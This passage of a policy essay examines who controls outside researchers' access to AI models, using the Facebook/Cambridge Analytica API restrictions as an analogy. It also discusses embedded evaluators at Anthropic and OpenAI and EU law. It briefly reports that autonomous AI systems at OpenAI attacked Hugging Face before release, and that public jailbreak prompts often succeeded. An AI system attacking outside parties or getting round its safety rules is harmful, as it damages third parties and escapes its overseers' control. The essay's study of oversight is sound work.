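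OpenAI and Cohere listed the topics that interested them most, which may have influenced what people proposed. OpenAI had also acknowledged that the outside experts who tested GPT-4 before release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. None of this proves that a company rejected a project because it was critical, but outsiders had so little information about how the companies chose that they would have had trouble finding out if one had.

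Harrington and Vermeulen therefore want an independent body to select researchers and authorise their access to models, data and internal documents. An earlier proposal they discuss would have a review board assess applications and advise developers, but developers could still refuse access.

They suspect a voluntary arrangement would fail, because the British government's AI Safety Institute had already struggled to test models before release, despite the companies' promises. They base their legal model on Article 40(4) of the DSA, which lets a platform object only on limited grounds. They would allow long-term monitoring as well as single projects, a lesson they draw from social media research.

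Writers on AI access also take from social media a distrust of what companies supply to researchers. Facebook, for example, gave Social Science One a dataset that was missing about half its data. These writers add that data researchers collected themselves from social media proved more reliable than data from the platforms' research APIs. An AI developer might likewise give researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses, so the writers recommend testing released models through the ordinary commercial API.

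They base their argument on social media research in general and on the DSA, and don't discuss the 2018 restrictions. They also point out that much research on AI models, unlike most research on social media, involves no personal data.

### Private conversations

Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit organisation, argues that testing a model without usage data shows which harms are possible but not which are happening. For example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections after researchers found that leading chatbots gave voters false information. Nobody outside Google could judge whether the restriction did more to prevent misinformation or to keep people from learning about politics, because they didn't know how many people had been asking such questions.

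On social media, outsiders can often see a problem themselves. When children started eating laundry detergent pods, researchers and journalists could find the posts and warn the public. If a chatbot recommended something equally dangerous, it would do so in separate private conversations, and only the company would have all of them.

The same privacy makes the records hard to share. People ask chatbots for medical advice, use them for therapy and sexual pleasure, and paste in their employers' confidential documents. Unlike people who comment on a political party's Page, they don't expect strangers to read what they write. Companies also have a commercial worry. Researchers at Berkeley built a capable chatbot for about $300 by training an existing model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

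Nicholas considers three ways to obtain usage data:

- **Donation by users.** People agree to share their conversations, though those who do may not be typical. A project called WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's models in exchange for the conversations, and found that publicly available prompts for getting round the safety rules worked 70% of the time.
- **Transparency reports.** The company publishes statistics, for instance on how often people ask about their health. This carries little privacy risk, but the company chooses what to count and how.
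- **Direct access.** Researchers analyse the company's own records. This avoids an unrepresentative sample, but it exposes people who never agreed to take part. Clean rooms and added noise might reduce the risk. When Nicholas wrote, in August 2024, no AI company was publicly known to have tried them for this purpose.

Nicholas writes that an API that reveals too much creates privacy risks, "as happened with Cambridge Analytica", while one that reveals too little is useless to researchers. The Cambridge Analytica example refers to the access Kogan had. Nicholas does not mention the restrictions that followed, but does say that the design of an API is "entirely subject to the platform's whims".

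The report's first recommendation is nevertheless an API through which users could donate conversations to researchers the company had vetted. The company would have no right to block publication. Nicholas suggests Twitter's former academic API as a model, but that API's closure points to the weakness of the idea, which is that a company can withdraw access.

Nicholas also asks lawmakers to protect browser extensions that let users donate conversations without the company's permission. The precedents are the Ad Observatory and a similar Instagram project by AlgorithmWatch, both of which Facebook shut down on privacy grounds.

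European law may offer another way to get usage data. Harrington and Vermeulen note that Article 40 could cover AI products that very large platforms build into their services. AlgorithmWatch reported in February 2024 that it and another group, AI Forensics, had asked Microsoft under Article 40(4) for data on the public's use of its Copilot chatbot. That route did not open until 20 months later. Nicholas questions whether Article 40 covers chatbots at all, since the law might treat conversations with them as private messaging.

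More recent work on AI does mention the 2018 restrictions, but in a different argument. Burnat and Davidson argue that closing platform APIs prevents outsiders from evaluating AI systems, by which they mainly mean the platforms' own.

They also claim that the closures "fundamentally undermine AI alignment research", because some methods of training language models depend on understanding how people react to AI outputs in the real world. This goes too far, because in one of the two methods they name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers themselves and don't need Facebook's API.

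## How far the comparison with AI models holds

None of these writers on AI access sets out a full argument from the 2018 restrictions. The following reconstruction joins their worries about AI companies to what scholars of social media reported about Facebook:

1. Where researchers' access depends on a company's permission, one person's misuse can end it for everyone.
2. The company gains from having less scrutiny.
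3. What the company offers instead does not restore what researchers lost.
4. AI developers are in the same position as Facebook was.

Research on AI models therefore needs a footing that the developer cannot withdraw alone.

The Facebook case establishes the claim about misuse, which needs only one example. The claim about scrutiny is partly true, but Facebook's motives remain unclear, and AI developers also gain from outside testers, who find flaws that a company's own staff miss. Customers and governments trust a clean report from an outsider more than the company's own assurance.

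The claim about substitutes applies poorly to AI models, because outsiders never had much access to the leading ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It later said that it had not had enough access to evaluate the models properly and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all letting it test their most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

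Voluntary access to AI models has been growing. This shows that companies can be persuaded to provide it, but it is weak evidence of what they would do after a scandal, since Facebook also gave generous access through its APIs for their first seven years.

### Whether AI developers are in Facebook's position

Facebook's API gave apps information about people who had never used those apps. A model API mostly returns newly generated text, so it mainly exposes what the model can do. A researcher who asks a chatbot how to break into a server invades nobody's privacy, so an AI developer would find it hard to justify restricting access on the privacy grounds Facebook gave in 2018.

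An AI developer could cite security as its reason for restricting researchers' access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, write that developers restrict access out of security concerns, while evaluators go without information they need. The paper, which the Royal United Services Institute published with Google's support, drew on 39 experts. The risks it lists include theft of the model, stolen logins and accidental exposure. These are more serious than anything a political scientist could have done with a party's public Facebook posts, so an AI developer that closed its research programmes after a leak would have a better excuse than Facebook had.

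Revenue is a stronger reason to expect a difference. Facebook made its money from advertising and didn't charge for its APIs, so it lost little revenue by closing the Pages API to researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell API access, and neither is likely to stop. But Facebook also kept serving businesses, letting shops schedule posts through approved apps after researchers could no longer collect comments. An AI developer could likewise keep selling API access while it bans red teaming, retires old model versions that researchers need to repeat an experiment, or withholds information that few customers want.

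Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no real counterpart in the Facebook case. The developer cannot withdraw them, so a researcher can fine-tune such a model, examine its internals and repeat the experiment ten years later. Open-weight models are often enough for studying general questions about how language models work. They can't show whether a particular closed model deceives its users, since a flaw in one model may be absent from another.

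These protections cover some kinds of research much better than others. Commercial sales protect researchers' ability to send prompts and read answers. They protect fine-tuning less, because a developer can stop offering it on its newest models, and they don't protect the study of a closed model's internals, because customers don't buy that access. Even reading raw chains of thought requires special permission. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists them among the things that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had to negotiate.

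A customer also can't see what happens before a model goes on sale. In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model inside the company may do damage long before its release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring, which no API reveals. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

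Usage data resemble Facebook's data most closely. They contain other people's private information, and developers don't need to share them to make money. Unlike Facebook's data before the 2018 restrictions, though, usage data have not been generally available to researchers.

The comparison is weak for research that needs only a model's answers. It is much stronger for research that needs access to fine-tuning, model internals, or training and usage data, because a developer could deny researchers this access and lose hardly any revenue.

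### The case for stricter vetting

A security officer at an AI company could draw the opposite lesson from Cambridge Analytica. Kogan was an academic, and he still passed on the data. On this view, Facebook trusted people too easily, and AI developers should vet researchers much more closely before giving them access.

There are good reasons to vet researchers more strictly. A university address is very weak evidence of what someone will do with access, and a researcher who obtained a dangerous model could do more harm than Kogan did. But Kogan would probably have passed vetting at the start. He registered his app before SCL approached him, so a reviewer would have seen a psychologist with a plausible interest in friendship and emotion. The problem arose when he converted the app to commercial use and Facebook wasn't checking. His case supports continued monitoring, and keeping the data on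 the company's own system, at least as strongly as it supports stricter initial vetting.

Strict vetting also limits who can do the research. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the highest of which limits knowledge of an unreleased model to the staff working on it, who refer to it by a codename. A doctoral student with a good idea has no comparable system, and if developers demand one from everyone, a handful of specialist organisations will do all the research.

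The reconstructed argument is about who can withdraw access, so none of this conflicts with it. A regulator can vet applicants as strictly as a company can. The two lessons conflict only if the developer must do the vetting itself, and nothing in the Kogan case suggests that it must.

### Stopping misuse without stopping research

The developer's power to revoke access is harder to deal with. Shevlane argues for keeping a model behind an API so that the developer can withdraw access when someone misuses it, but the developer can disable a critic's account in the same way.

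A developer can limit the damage by withdrawing less access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into which part of the model a developer shares, what people may do with it, and who may do it. A developer worried about criminals fine-tuning its model could then stop the public from fine-tuning it but still let universities do so. Facebook did not distinguish between universities and the public in this way when it restricted its APIs in April 2018.

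Kembery and colleagues also want companies to publish their criteria for extending access and rolling it back. They suggest that governments consider how to help people who are harmed when a company withdraws access. Published criteria would make arbitrary decisions easier to spot, but the developer would still be judging its own decisions.

European law goes further by taking the decision to end a researcher's access away from the platform. Under Article 40(10) of the Digital Services Act, a platform that suspects a vetted researcher of breaking the conditions can report this to the national coordinator that approved the project. The coordinator investigates, gives the researcher a chance to respond, and decides whether to end the access. The platform still runs the servers and could cut the researcher off itself, but doing so would break the law.

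So the two powers can be separated legally, even if not technically. An AI version would need to work faster, because someone with a stolen login to a powerful model could do serious harm within hours. The developer would need to be able to suspend an account immediately, and an outside body would then decide within days whether the suspension should stand. That body would need people who understand the security evidence, and the developer would have to face a penalty for ignoring its rulings.

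Suppose a vetted researcher passes an unreleased model's training methods to a rival company. If all outside access depends on the developer's permission, the developer can end every evaluation it hosts, including those by people who had no part in the leak. Ending them would not recover the information, just as closing the Pages API did not recover what Kogan had passed on. If the developer shared power with an outside body, the developer would suspend the researcher and perhaps the rest of the team, the outside body would decide what happened next, and other organisations would continue their work.

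How much access a developer should suspend after a breach depends on what leaked and how. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. Replacing the key and tightening security is a reasonable response to such an incident. A leak of model weights would be more serious because nobody could recall the copies, and a developer could fairly pause all access to weights until it knew how the thief had got in.

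In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. This is about as good a reason for restricting a model as a developer can have. The restriction also meant that the company announcing the danger chose who could examine the model, and everyone else had to judge the danger from what became public.

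The Mythos case differs from Facebook's because the public never had access to the model. But it shows that a company can decide whether to release a model without also deciding who gets to study it. Anthropic could have withheld the model from the public and let an independent body choose a few more testers, on terms as strict as those for Glasswing. Each additional tester would have added a little risk, which someone would have had to weigh against the value of a second opinion on how dangerous the model was.

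### Who decides under the arrangements of 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. EU law supplies three other footings.

| Footing | Who selects | Who can hold back findings | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | Anthropic, by redaction | Anthropic can decline to continue |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI, by redaction and other limits | The pilots run for fixed terms; OpenAI can decline to extend them |
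| Commission evaluations under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, by criteria it publishes | The developer's disclosure policy can delay them | The developer, within its commitments |
| Article 40(4) of the DSA | A national coordinator | The platform can object before it releases data | The coordinator |

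Anthropic's arrangement is the more generous of the two company schemes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives a METR team "employee-like access" and lets METR publish the results. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

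METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that METR could not discuss.

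Readers of that report have to take a good deal on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have reached a different conclusion from it. Commercial secrecy is a believable motive for the redactions, since competitors would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. But redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. In its report on the four companies earlier in the year, METR said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

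A month before Anthropic announced its terms, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too small and too close socially to AI companies' staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The last objection is the strongest. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic seems to recognise this difference, and aims to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

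OpenAI's scheme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

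Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to check. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Under a restriction quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

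Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the scheme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI set it up voluntarily. That is fair, but OpenAI is also free to end it.

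The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access that a developer cannot withdraw. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, either to check that a developer is obeying the Act or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission decides what to investigate, and academics cannot use the Act to make a developer give them access for their own research.

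The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to supporting research. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to sue evaluators who follow certain rules, much as Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the developer still selects the evaluators. It can also decline to sign, but must then show the Commission that it meets its obligations in some other way.

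Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers pursue their own questions, but only about designated online platforms and search engines. AI models as such are neither, so the article covers ChatGPT only to the extent that the Commission designates the product or part of it. ChatGPT's search feature fits the law best, and OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million. Designation would let vetted researchers request data on, for example, how often the search feature misinforms voters. They might still have to fight for access to private conversations, and a right to data about a service's risks probably wouldn't let them fine-tune the model behind it or examine its weights.
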